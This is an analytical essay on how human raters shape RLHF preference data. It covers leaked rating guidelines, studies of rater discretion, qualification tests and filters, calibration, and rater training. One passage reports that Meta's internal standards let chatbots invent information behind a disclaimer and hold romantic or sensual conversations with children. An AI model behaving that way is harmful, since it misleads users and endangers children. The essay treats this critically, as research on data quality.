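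Another leak from Surge raises the question of whose judgement raters apply. In 2025 Business Insider obtained a spreadsheet of websites that Surge's workers were to use or avoid while fine-tuning Claude. According to beSpacific's *Here’s the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic’s AI*, which reproduces part of the story, the approved sites included Bloomberg, Harvard University and the New England Journal of Medicine, while the sites to avoid included The New York Times and Reddit. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* adds that the file was in an open Google Drive folder until Business Insider pointed it out.

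The list determines which sources a worker may rely on. A worker who finds support for a claim only in The New York Times has to look for another source or treat the claim as unsupported. Anthropic said that the vendor, Surge, had made the list without Anthropic's involvement. If so, workers who followed the list carefully were applying the judgement of somebody at Surge, and checking how often they agreed with one another would not have revealed this.

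### Acceptable is not the same as better

According to an August 2025 Reuters report quoted in Willison (2025), *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids*, Meta's internal chatbot standards run to more than 200 pages and define what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's AI products. The standards don't rank one acceptable answer above another. eWeek's *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children* notes that acceptable outputs were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable".

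That qualification protects less than it might seem to. According to PC Gamer, Meta's standards allowed a chatbot to make up information as long as it added a disclaimer. If one answer to a medical question invents a treatment and warns that it may be wrong, and another admits to not knowing, the standards allow both and give a rater no reason to prefer the honest one. If raters find the invented treatment more satisfying to read, they will choose it, and training will make such answers more common. Other guidelines at Meta may have covered this choice. But a list of what is allowed can only rule answers out, so raters need some other basis for choosing among those that remain.

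The standards also allowed romantic or sensual conversations with children. According to Global News, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Dawn's *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* reports that Meta removed the passages on flirting and romantic roleplay with children after Reuters asked about them.

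### How often do principles settle the choice?

The leaks show what particular rules leave open but not how often raters run into the gaps. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) try to measure this in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*. They borrow the idea of discretion from law, where a judge must weigh principles that conflict or don't fully cover the case. A rater's discretion is the freedom she has to decide which answer is better.

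Their method takes a pair of answers and a list of principles, and asks of each principle separately which answer follows it better. The result is +1 for one answer, −1 for the other and 0 if the principle favours neither. Every pair then falls under exactly one heading:

- **Consensus:** at least one principle favours an answer, and no principle favours the other.
- **Conflict:** at least one principle favours each answer.
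- **Indifference:** no principle favours either.

In one example from Buyl and colleagues, "Take an aspirin" is the more helpful answer, while "See a doctor" better follows the principle of referring people to experts. These principles conflict, so a rater who picks either answer puts one principle above the other. When the principles agree (consensus), the rater has nothing left to decide, so Buyl and colleagues call a choice against the consensus arbitrary. When no principle favors either answer (indifference), the rater can choose either one, and the principles cannot explain her choice.

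They applied this to two public collections of human preferences: the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF, and PKU-SafeRLHF, which records separately which answer is more helpful and which is safer. Neither came with a full list of principles, so the researchers used 21 that had served as starting points for Collective Constitutional AI, an earlier project to write a chatbot's rules with public input. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge each pair of answers under each principle.

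The principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of pairs, and in the rest they either agreed or had no bearing. Where they agreed, human raters still chose the answer the principles did not favor 28.9% of the time in HH-RLHF and 14.4% of the time in PKU-SafeRLHF.

Where two principles conflicted, Buyl and colleagues counted how often raters sided with each one. They turned these counts into weights with the same kind of formula that turns raters' choices into scores. No principle won every time, but raters in HH-RLHF gave the most weight to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. They gave the least to being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech, which fits a dataset about avoiding harm.

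The researchers then did the same for reward models and language models, and compared each model's ranking of the principles with the raters'. A difference of 0% means the two rankings are identical, 100% means one is the reverse of the other, and unrelated rankings would differ by about 50%.

| Judge | Against consensus, HH-RLHF | Against consensus, PKU | Difference from raters' ranking, HH-RLHF | Difference from raters' ranking, PKU |
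|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 28.9% | 14.4% | | |
| Llama-3 8B reward model | 21.8% | 13.6% | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Mistral-7B reward model | 22.9% | 13.1% | 20.5% | 16.1% |
| Llama-3 8B after RLHF | 67.3% | 50.3% | 71.2% | 51.9% |
| Mistral-7B after RLHF | 9.1% | 60.1% | 43.9% | 48.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% | 52.8% | 16.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% | 36.6% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% | 35.1% | 25.1% |

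The reward models learned the raters' priorities fairly well. The 21 principles form 210 pairs, and the Llama reward model ordered about 30 of them (14.3%) differently from the raters. The rankings of the commercial models of the time were closer to one another than to the raters' ranking, and tended to put democracy, human rights and respect for non-Western views near the top. A developer who replaced human raters with one of these models would change which principles take priority, even if the written principles stayed the same.

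The results for the small language models are harder to interpret. Training them with the reward models did not bring their rankings closer to the raters', and Buyl and colleagues conclude that discretion may not carry over from reward model to language model. But they measured this by showing the language model two answers and asking which was better. RLHF trains a model to write good answers, and a model that does this well might still be poor at comparing them. Llama's 50% on PKU-SafeRLHF is no different from chance, and Mistral's rate is 9% on one dataset and 60% on the other, so the comparison task may have been too hard for them.

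### Were the raters arbitrary?

"Arbitrary" is a strong word for these raters, because they never saw the 21 principles and, in HH-RLHF, defined harm for themselves. The measure also depends on GPT-4o, as the researchers acknowledge, so GPT-4o's own rate of under 1% mostly reflects its agreement with itself.

A pair of answers counts as a consensus even if only one principle, such as "be helpful", slightly favours one answer and the other 20 favour neither. A rater might then pick the other answer for a reason the principles don't cover, such as that it is funnier or half the length.

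Some of the raters' departures from the consensus were probably careless mistakes. If so, a reward model trained on their choices should depart from it less often, because training averages out such mistakes. In HH-RLHF, the reward model departed about 22% of the time, compared with 29% for the raters. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the two rates differed by about one percentage point. The reward model's remaining departures are more likely to reflect a standard that many raters shared but the list lacked, or mistakes by GPT-4o.

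The analysis also pools the judgments of all the raters of a dataset. If half of them always put avoiding harm above helpfulness and the other half always did the opposite, each rater would treat one principle as absolute, but the pooled data would show that neither principle always won. So the finding that no principle was absolute might be true of individual raters, or only of the pooled data.

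Even with these reservations, the definitions show why longer guidelines can't do away with discretion. Buyl and colleagues point out that adding principles leaves fewer pairs without guidance but creates more conflicts, while making principles narrower does the reverse. A rough calculation gives a sense of the scale. Suppose each of n principles bears on one pair in ten, favours either answer equally often and is independent of the others. Then

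chance of indifference = 0.9ⁿ

chance of conflict = 1 − 2 × 0.95ⁿ + 0.9ⁿ

With five principles, 59% of pairs get no guidance and 4% get contradictory guidance. With 21, the figures are 11% and 43%, and with 50, they are under 1% and 85%. Real principles overlap, since a racist answer is often also cruel, which probably helps explain why the observed rate of conflict was well below 43%. But a company that adds a rule for every awkward case should expect its raters to complain, as the Project Lily reviewer did, that the rules clash. It would also have to say which rule takes priority.

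### Detailed rules or room for judgement?

A good argument for detailed rules is that training amplifies small majorities. When a company leaves a disputed question to its raters, a 55% majority among them can become 88% in the model at β = 0.1. Whoever happened to be rating has then more or less settled the question for the model, even though the guidelines left it open. If the company writes a rule instead, the rule at least has an author, and someone can object to it.

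Coyne similarly argues that a company remains answerable for the result when raters extend its judgement, but has some grounds for saying that other people made the decision when raters provide evidence or exercise authority. Buyl and colleagues more bluntly compare present practice to a kangaroo court, in which raters hold unchecked power and give no reasons. The comparison is a little unfair to raters, who are usually given nowhere to write their reasons.

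Meta's standards are the best argument for letting raters use their own judgement. Without them, most raters would surely have rejected an answer that flirted with a child, but a rater who followed the standards could not mark it as a violation. A bad rule affects the ratings of everyone who follows it, not just those of one rater with bad judgement. Several departments had approved the standards, which evidently wasn't enough to catch this rule.

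Rules also need examples, and raters may learn more from an example than its author intended. Mihir Parmar and colleagues studied this effect, which they call instruction bias, in 14 datasets for testing language understanding. The instructions often contained examples with a recognisable pattern, and the crowd workers reproduced the pattern in the items they wrote. The effect may be weaker in preference data, because choosing between two answers gives people less opportunity to copy a pattern than writing does. Still, if every good answer in the guidelines happens to open with a sentence of sympathy, a rater could reasonably conclude that good answers should open that way.

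Easy examples cause a different problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many new examples in OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave teach little about hard cases, because several considerations already settle the answers. The same would be true of easy examples in guidelines for raters. Raters already know that a chatbot shouldn't heap praise on a terrible business plan, so they need harder examples, such as a plan that is probably bad from a user who has already resigned from her job.

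Coyne recommends that companies stop asking raters for one overall verdict and instead match the raters' role to each question. A company may set its model's tone by its own taste, but it should find out what the community considers offensive and ask people with medical knowledge about a medicine dose. Coyne favours giving a representative group real authority over political controversies, such as whether a model should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer.

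The election example is awkward because the question has a factual answer, as Coyne accepts, yet a representative group might well vote that the model should not answer it, since many members dislike the answer. A defender could reply that the group decides only whether the model should engage, and that a company has no better claim to decide this for everyone. That reply will not persuade people who think a model should always state a known fact.

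Someone also has to combine the separate judgements, because the model gives one answer. If the more accurate answer about a dose is also the ruder one, somebody must decide how much rudeness to accept for the extra accuracy. Coyne admits that this choice again raises the question of whose judgement should count.

Buyl and colleagues want datasets to record the reasons for discretionary choices. This would show whether the rater who rejected the joke about priests found it cruel, thought the company would find it cruel, or just didn't find it funny. Recording a reason would take longer than clicking on a response, and the raters who spoke to the Guardian were already short of time.

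## Whose judgements survive qualification tests and quality filters?

Raters can use their discretion only if they are hired, and several of the projects described above hired raters who agreed with the project's leaders on a set of test items. A candidate who disagrees loses the same mark whether she read carelessly or read carefully and preferred something else.

Suppose candidates hold one of two outlooks. The leaders and 60% of candidates think a model should be blunt about a user's mistakes, and the other 40% think it should be gentle. On each test item, a blunt candidate matches the leaders with probability 0.85 and a gentle one with probability 0.65. The test has ten items, and candidates need eight matches to pass. For a candidate who matches with probability p,

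chance of passing = 45p⁸(1 − p)² + 10p⁹(1 − p) + p¹⁰

About 82% of blunt candidates and 26% of gentle ones pass. Out of 1,000 candidates, that is 492 blunt and 105 gentle ones, so the blunt share rises from 60% of the pool to 82% of the qualified raters.

The gentle candidates may be just as careful as the others. Suppose everyone makes mistakes on 15% of items, and the two outlooks call for different answers on two items in seven. Gentle candidates then match the leaders 85% of the time where the outlooks agree and 15% of the time where they differ, for an average of 65%.

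The same test can turn a minority into a majority. If blunt candidates made up 40% of the pool, they would make up 68% of those who pass.

A longer test selects more strongly for blunt candidates because luck plays a smaller part, which is also why longer tests are normally better. With 40 items and a pass mark of 32, about 86% of blunt candidates and 3% of gentle ones pass, so blunt candidates make up 60% of the pool but 98% of the qualified raters.

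If a test had only factual items, and blunt and gentle candidates both got 85% of them right, 82% of each group would pass and the split would stay at 60/40. Careless candidates who got only 65% right would mostly fail, whatever their outlook. Knowledge and outlook can still be correlated, so even this test may shift the mix a little. It also can't identify people who share the company's taste, which is a drawback if the raters' job is to extend the designers' judgement. A project that needs both factual knowledge and shared taste could score the factual and contested items separately, which would at least show why a candidate had failed.

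Some projects openly select raters by outlook. The documentation of *FACET* (2023), a benchmark for the fairness of computer-vision systems, lists raters with "a clear bias in their annotations" as a harmful perspective. The project screened them out by keeping only raters who scored well on its training items. Excluding biased raters is a reasonable aim for a fairness benchmark, but the people who wrote the answer key also decided what counted as bias.

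### Filters that remove dissent

Projects also drop raters after work has started, often because their ratings differ from other people's. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of such filters on subjective tasks and found that they often removed people who disagreed rather than spammers. Most spammers' answers were distributed much like everyone else's, and those who stood out tended to give nearly the same answer every time, whereas the filters tend to assume that spammers answer at random. Someone who marks every comment "harmless" to finish sooner will look very consistent, and if most comments are harmless, she will also agree with most other raters.

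*Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues, 2024) examines the politics of the people such a filter removes. The study applied CrowdTruth, which scores raters by how well they agree with others, to two collections of online comments rated for offensiveness or toxicity. Dropping everyone with a score below 0.1 removed 12 raters who leaned Republican, 3 who leaned Democrat and 2 independents from one collection, and 8 or 9 of each from the other.

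These numbers are small, and they show mainly that the same filter can affect groups unequally on one set of comments and about equally on another. But Republicans also agreed with one another less than Democrats or independents did. In one collection their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.19, compared with 0.28 and 0.29 for the other two groups, and the other collection showed a smaller gap in the same direction. A group whose members hold varied opinions will do badly under any rule that rewards agreement, even if the project recruited all groups in equal numbers.

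### Raters who disagree with themselves

A filter could instead check whether a rater's own answers are consistent. This looks fairer, because someone with unpopular views can pass as easily as anyone else. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should run such checks before considering how to combine people's preferences, since some ratings may not express a preference. They draw on survey research going back to Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart, and concluded that they had answered without having an opinion.

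Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same thing in ratings of AI by reanalysing two public datasets. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people from around the world talked to language models and scored the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", without guidelines. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find identical or similar items that one person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores were at least 15 points apart.

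| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| What people scored | Quality of answers, 1–100 | Harmfulness of prompts, 0–100 |
| Pairs compared | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (20%) | 240 (36%) |
| Median rater's own rate | 56% | 37% |
| Cases left under a stricter definition | 44 | 78 (12%) |

The larger figures exaggerate the problem. The prompt was identical in all but one of PRISM's 136 inconsistent pairs, but the answer was also identical in only 65, so people were scoring different text about half the time. The model was also the same in 44 of those 65 pairs.

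The median rater's rate of 56% is also hard to reconcile with an overall rate of 20%. It fits much better with a check in the paper's appendix, in which 55% of 43,933 PRISM pairs were inconsistent. That is about 31 pairs for each of some 1,400 people, who were each asked to hold only six conversations, so most of those pairs can hardly be repeats. PRISM showed people up to four answers to their opening question, and the pairs are probably mostly different answers to the same question, which raters should be free to score differently.

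No rater in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice. The 673 comparisons come from seven pairs of similar prompts. Three pairs ask for the same thing in different words. In the other four, one prompt is worse and should get a higher score, but the count of 240 includes about 106 cases in which a rater did score it clearly higher. The stricter count excludes these cases. By that count, scores differed by more than 30 points in 17% of ratings of the equivalent pairs, and raters scored the less bad prompt clearly higher in 8% of ratings of the others. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the same request in different technical language.

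Ghafouri and colleagues sorted PRISM's 44 strict cases by hand. They judged that the rater had no real preference in 25 cases and had made one up on the spot in 14, based on whatever the rater happened to notice. They attributed four to confusion or inattention, and one to a real but unsettled opinion. In one case, a rater wrote "Hello", the model replied "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and the rater scored this exchange 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

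Those scores seem unlikely to reflect a settled preference about a greeting, but the same answer might look excellent next to three duller greetings and poor next to three livelier ones. The slider also showed no number, so a rater could not easily repeat an earlier score, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that scales of this kind make a person's ratings noisier. Drifting scores do less damage in most preference data, where raters only pick the better of two answers. The 44 cases include only scores that differed by 15 points or more, so we can't use them to estimate how often people scored a repeated answer consistently.

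### Are lenient raters less consistent?

Ghafouri and colleagues split the PluriHarms raters at the median by consistency and report that the less consistent half gave harm scores 13 points lower on average. The correlation between raters' inconsistency and their average harm scores was −0.65. According to the paper's summary, filtering out the inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. If this is right, removing unreliable raters would also make a safety dataset stricter.

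The meaning of the result depends on the measure, which is different from the one in the table. Three language models sorted the prompts into themes such as child harm or privacy, and the researchers kept the labels on which all three agreed. For each rater, and each theme in which she had rated at least five prompts, they then calculated

inconsistency = variance of her scores within the theme / average variance of random sets of her scores

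A ratio far below 1 counts as consistent, while a ratio near 1 means that a rater's scores vary as much within a theme as in a random selection. This measure counts similar scores across a theme as a sign of stable views. But Li and colleagues deliberately wrote prompts that range from benign to plainly harmful, so two prompts on the same theme may deserve very different scores.

The formula accounts for people who score everything near the top, who might otherwise look consistent only because their scores have no room to vary. Their scores also vary little across the whole set, so both variances shrink and the ratio stays near 1. The formula does not account for someone who bunches her scores near the top only on harmful themes.

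Two invented raters, Anna and Beth, score five prompts about child harm. Anna gives them 90, 92, 95, 95 and 98. Of all 150 prompts in the set, she scores two thirds at about 95 and the rest at about 5. Her variance is 9.5 within the theme and about 1,800 overall, a ratio of about 0.005. Beth gives the five prompts 20, 40, 60, 80 and 95, and spreads her scores for the full set evenly over the scale. Her variance is 905 within the theme and about 833 overall, a ratio of about 1.1. Beth counts as highly inconsistent, though she may have put the five prompts in the right order and might give the same scores again next week. Her average for the theme is 59, and Anna's is 94.

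So the measure could produce a link between consistency and severity even if strict and lenient raters were equally reliable. It is unknown how much of the 13 points this accounts for. Asking the same people to rate some of the prompts again a week later would help to find out.

The summary also overstates what a filter would do. The 13 points are the gap between the two halves of the raters, so dropping the less consistent half would raise the average by only about 6.6 points. To count flipped verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and checked whether most of them scored it above 50. Draws from the more consistent half gave a different verdict from draws from all the raters on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and draws from the less consistent half did so on 11 (7%). Only the sum of the two, 28 prompts, comes close to 18.6%. Filtering out the less consistent raters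 would therefore change about one verdict in nine, which is still a lot for a step that a project might describe as cleaning its data. Some of those changes might also have appeared with a random half of the raters, but the paper does not make that comparison.

Checking the demographics of the remaining raters would probably not reveal such a shift. Age, education, politics, religion and several psychological measures explained almost none of the differences in how inconsistent raters were. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that a project can't screen out inconsistent raters by their traits. This also implies that a filter could remove many of the more permissive raters while leaving the mix of ages and political loyalties roughly unchanged. Li and colleagues similarly found that all the traits together explained only about 2% of the variation in harm scores, although more educated, male and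 liberal raters tended to give lower scores.

Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or down-weighting inconsistent raters would improve a reward model. They recommend starting with a cheap check that repeats 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. They estimate that repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 job. The check would catch people who click at random, with no need to compare raters with one another.

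Even checks that repeat an item to test consistency may favour raters who follow simple rules. One PRISM participant scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 the first time and 54 later. She may have found it balanced at first and evasive the second time, both sensible reactions. A rater who marks down every neutral answer would easily have passed such a check.

### What disputed items contain

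Projects filter samples as well as raters. *Omni-Reward* (2025), a project on reward models for several kinds of media, removed 15% of its samples because its raters, a small group of PhD students, could not agree on which output was better. The public version of NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 also leaves out samples on which raters disagreed strongly.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual ratings behind HelpSteer2 and another dataset, MultiPref, to see what causes such disagreements. Each pair of answers had at least three raters. They called a pair diverging if raters favoured different answers and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 24% of pairs in HelpSteer2 and 39% in MultiPref diverged. They then classified samples of these pairs by hand under four broad headings: unclear requests, style, refusals and errors.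 The table gives the main causes, and a pair can have more than one.

| Cause of disagreement | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear request | Told to pretend to be a database server, one answer describes itself and the other starts acting as one | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 356 words or 53 on whether to give a gold or silver necklace | 38% | 44% |
| Format | A numbered list or headings | 20% | 32% |
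| Taste | Two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Whether to refuse for safety | A question about physically disciplining a pet | 16% | 0% |
| How to refuse | Two ways of rejecting a prejudiced question | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | A mathematical answer that names the wrong method | 14% | 24% |

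More than three quarters of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an unclear request. The classification is itself partly subjective. When three of the researchers sorted the same pairs, their kappa was just under 0.6. But a great many pairs would have to be misclassified for careless rating to explain most of the disagreements.

Dropping disputed pairs removes some mistakes, since errors contributed to about one in seven of them in MultiPref and one in four in HelpSteer2. It also discards much of the raters' judgements about length and, in MultiPref, about when and how to refuse. People will still ask the finished model how to discipline a dog, for example. The reward model will then score the possible answers by extrapolating from easier cases, and the raters who disagreed about that question will have no influence on the result.

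Keeping disputed pairs and labelling them by majority vote records which answer won but not how divided the raters were. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on combined HelpSteer2 scores, which run from 1 to 5. The model scored the two answers 1.57 points apart where raters had agreed and 1.22 points apart where they had diverged, so its scores gave little indication of which questions had divided people. The researchers also trained models to predict the spread of opinion, and these were better at distinguishing the two kinds of case.

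### Raters who never took the test

The main evidence that a screening test need not narrow a model's appeal comes from InstructGPT. OpenAI hired a second group of raters, who took no screening test and produced no training data, and they preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's about as often as the screened raters did. If the test had selected people with unusual tastes, and the model had learned those tastes, the second group should have preferred its answers less often.

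The two groups were probably much alike, however. They came from the same suppliers, and Ouyang and colleagues describe the raters who produced the training data as mostly English-speaking people in the United States or Southeast Asia. Of the 19 who answered a survey, about three quarters were under 35. The experiment compares people who passed a test with people from the same suppliers who never took it, so it provides little evidence about people outside that pool.

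The comparison was also easy. Screened raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, partly because GPT-3 often failed to do what the user had asked, which blunt and gentle raters alike would mark down. Few of the prompts were about divisive subjects, either. In the test portion of the reward model's data, about 11% were requests for opinionated content and fewer than 1% for a moral judgement.

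In a second experiment, Ouyang and colleagues divided their screened raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted the choices of raters they had learned from 72.4% of the time, and those of the left-out group 69.6% of the time. The small drop suggests that the models had not simply memorised individual raters' quirks. But all the raters had passed the same test, so any taste it selected for would also be present in the left-out group and would help the models predict that group's choices.

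Ouyang and colleagues call the work with unscreened raters preliminary and say that broader groups of users and prompts on which people disagree need more study. A more demanding study would train one model on the choices of raters who passed the test and another on the choices of everyone who applied, then have applicants who failed the test compare the two models' answers to divisive prompts.

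## Do training and calibration improve judgement or only agreement?

Raters who pass a qualification test still disagree with one another, and projects use calibration to reduce that disagreement. Calibration doesn't necessarily make them better judges, since a group can settle on a bad standard as easily as on a good one.

### A calibration round

Suppose five raters start by judging the same 30 pairs of answers to everyday questions, each working alone. In one pair, a user has asked how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. One answer gives a number of days, and the other adds half a page on cooling, containers and reheating. The raters work alone because if they discussed the pairs before choosing, five matching choices might reflect one confident person's opinion.

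The project's leaders then compare the raters' choices with one another and with the reference answers. If only one rater misses a reference item, she has probably misread something, but if all five miss it, the guidelines may be unclear or the leaders may have chosen the wrong answer. Leaders who count every miss as a rater's mistake will not find these problems.

Next, the raters explain their choices. Three picked the long answer about rice because the guidelines ask for "complete" answers, and two picked the short one because the user only wanted a number. The leaders might add a sentence to the guidelines saying that an answer is complete once it covers the question and any serious risk. Raters could still disagree about the rice answers, since badly stored rice can cause food poisoning. Earlier choices followed the old wording, so the leaders should label them as such or collect them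 again.

The raters then judge alone again, mostly on new pairs. If they agree on pairs they have just discussed, they may only be remembering what the group decided.

Weeks later, the leaders mix old pairs into new batches to check for drift, a gradual change in the standard that raters apply. They should expect some answers to change even without drift. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same model answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer both times in only 68% of 75 comparisons.

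The direction of the changes helps to separate drift from noise. If a rater changes her choice on 30 of 100 old pairs, her standard has probably shifted if 26 of the changes favour longer answers, but probably not if they split evenly between longer and shorter ones. Checks that only compare raters with each other miss a shift by the whole group, which is a real risk when the same people keep discussing cases.

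Calibration also has limits on difficult material. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), pairs of human experts scored conversations for skill in conflict resolution and project management. After several rounds of calibration, their agreement (kappa) was still only 0.45 to 0.64. Written definitions alone may improve agreement less. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people compared 60 pairs of stories, with definitions of qualities such as empathy and authenticity at the top of the page. In 12 of 18 statistical analyses, choices varied more between people than between pairs of stories.

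### Agreement can rise while judgement gets worse

Measurement researchers distinguish reliability, which is how consistent the results are, from validity, which is whether they measure what they are meant to. Agreement between raters is a kind of reliability, so raters can agree closely even when their ratings have low validity.

Two raters compare concise answers with thorough ones. Each picks the concise answer 60% of the time, independently of the other. They both choose the concise answer on 36% of pairs (0.6 × 0.6) and the thorough one on 16% (0.4 × 0.4), so they agree on 52%. After being told to favour thoroughness, each picks the concise answer only 10% of the time, still independently, and agreement rises to 82% (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9).

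The raters' preference has reversed in the process. With β = 0.5 and even starting odds, the trained model would give the concise answer about 1% of the time instead of 69%.

Kappa is zero both times because 52% and 82% agreement is exactly what chance would produce between raters with those leanings. The raters share a general preference for one kind of answer but no common view of which pairs are exceptions.

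This warning appears in kappa only if the project labels the choices "concise" and "thorough". If it records them as "left" and "right", with the answers in random order, chance agreement is 50% both before and after the instruction. Kappa then rises from 0.04 to 0.64, and the raters seem to have gone from choosing almost at random to sharing a solid standard.

Whether the raters now judge better depends on what users need. The last two rows of the table are based on the assumption that every pair has a right answer and that only the raters' general leaning helps them find it.

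| | Before the instruction | After the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Each rater picks the concise answer | 60% | 10% |
| Raw agreement | 52% | 82% |
| Kappa, choices labelled concise or thorough | 0 | 0 |
| Kappa, choices labelled left or right | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Accuracy if the concise answer is right on 60% of pairs | 52% | 42% |
| Accuracy if the concise answer is right on 10% of pairs | 42% | 82% |

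Agreement does put limits on accuracy. When two raters disagree about a pair that has a right answer, one of them must be right. When they agree, they are both right or both wrong. So if they agree on a share *a* of pairs,

(1 − a)/2 ≤ average accuracy ≤ (1 + a)/2

As raters agree more, the range of their possible average accuracy widens in both directions. At 52% agreement, average accuracy must lie between 24% and 76%, while at 82% it can be anywhere from 9% to 91%.

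### Evidence from job appraisal

To find out whether training improves judgement, researchers need a standard of accuracy separate from the raters' agreement. Psychologists have worked on this problem for decades in job appraisal, where managers score employees.

Early training programmes warned raters against common errors, such as leniency and the halo effect, in which one good impression raises every score. Raters learned to avoid scores that looked like errors, but their accuracy hardly improved. H. John Bernardin and Earl Pence reported in 1980 that such training could create new response habits and make ratings less accurate. For example, a manager who has learned to distrust uniformly high scores may mark down an employee who really is good at everything.

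Frame-of-reference training, which Bernardin and M. Ronald Buckley proposed in 1981, teaches a shared standard instead. In a typical session of about 45 minutes, a trainer defines each quality and describes what good and poor performance look like. The raters then watch a video of an employee, score the employee and compare their scores, and the trainer explains what each score should have been. The session is much like a calibration round, except that the trainer's answer is final.

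Woehr and Huffcutt (1994), in *Rater training for performance appraisal*, set out a framework for comparing frame-of-reference training with three other methods, including error training. They looked separately at halo, leniency, rating accuracy and observation accuracy. Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), in *Rater training revisited*, repeated the analysis with more than four times as many studies and concluded that frame-of-reference training improves accuracy, though more on some measures than others. Borman's differential accuracy, which roughly measures whether a rater ranks people correctly on a given quality, was among the measures that improved most. This is encouraging for preference data, because choosing between two answers also means ranking them.

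However, "accurate" in these studies usually means close to scores that a few experts have agreed on. The research shows that people can learn an expert standard in under an hour, but it does not show whether the standard is right. Such training suits projects that need raters to apply the designers' judgement, but not surveys of public opinion.

The results also depend on what the untrained group does. McCusker and Hauenstein (2017), in *Rater training*, argued that earlier studies used weak control groups, which made improvement too easy to show. They designed a more demanding control group and tested the parts of the training separately. Practice ratings improved accuracy, and feedback on the practice improved it further. The training content, which explained the standard, made raters agree more but did not make them more accurate than the control group.

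This is a single experiment, but it separates gains in accuracy from gains in agreement better than any study of AI raters. It suggests that presenting a project's guidelines in a long meeting could raise agreement among raters without improving their accuracy. The OpenAI summarisation project showed raters the researchers' choice right after they had made their own, which is closer to the part of the experiment that improved accuracy.

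### Training raters in a driving game

In the nearest equivalent in AI research, *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare short clips from a game in which a delivery van drives on a grid of streets. They first taught everyone the scoring. The van loses one point for each move, or two on brick, and gains one for a coin. It gains 50 points at its destination and loses 50 if it hits a sheep, and either event ends the trip.

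The researchers wanted to see whether they could get people to choose by a particular rule, or "preference model". They considered three ways of scoring a clip:

- **Partial return** adds up the points the van collects during the clip.
- **Regret** adds up what each move costs compared with the best move available at that moment. Lower is better.
- **Change in expected return** takes the points collected, adds the best total the van can expect from where it ends up, and subtracts the best total it could have expected at the start.

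A developer can put any of these scores into the Bradley-Terry formula.

Suppose van A picks up a coin on each of three moves, so it loses no points, but it drives away from its destination and can earn at most 44 more. Van B loses three points driving straight towards its destination and can still earn 48. A has the better partial return, 0 to −3, but B has the lower regret because it can still finish with 45 points, while A can finish with at most 44.

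Regret and change in expected return produce the same judgement when outcomes don't depend on chance. They differ in cases like a winning lottery ticket, where the buyer ends up richer but made a poor decision. Most of the experiments involved no chance, so the researchers mainly compared partial return with regret.

They tried three interventions, each with a randomly chosen control group. In one, they displayed the relevant score beside each clip without telling people to use it. This is impossible in ordinary rating work, where nobody knows the true score, but it tested whether people's judgements could be influenced at all.

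Another intervention trained people to calculate the score. They judged six practice pairs without guidance, then saw a worked example and judged six more with feedback. Finally, they heard which mistakes to avoid and practised on another six. The last intervention only reworded the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", while others saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" (for partial return) or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" (for regret).

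The table gives the share of choices that matched the target rule.

| Intervention | Target rule | People, intervention / control | Control | With intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the score | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Showing the score | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
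| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Rewording | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Rewording | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| Rewording, game with luck | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Rewording, game with luck | Regret | 10 / 10 | 65.9% | 61.2% |

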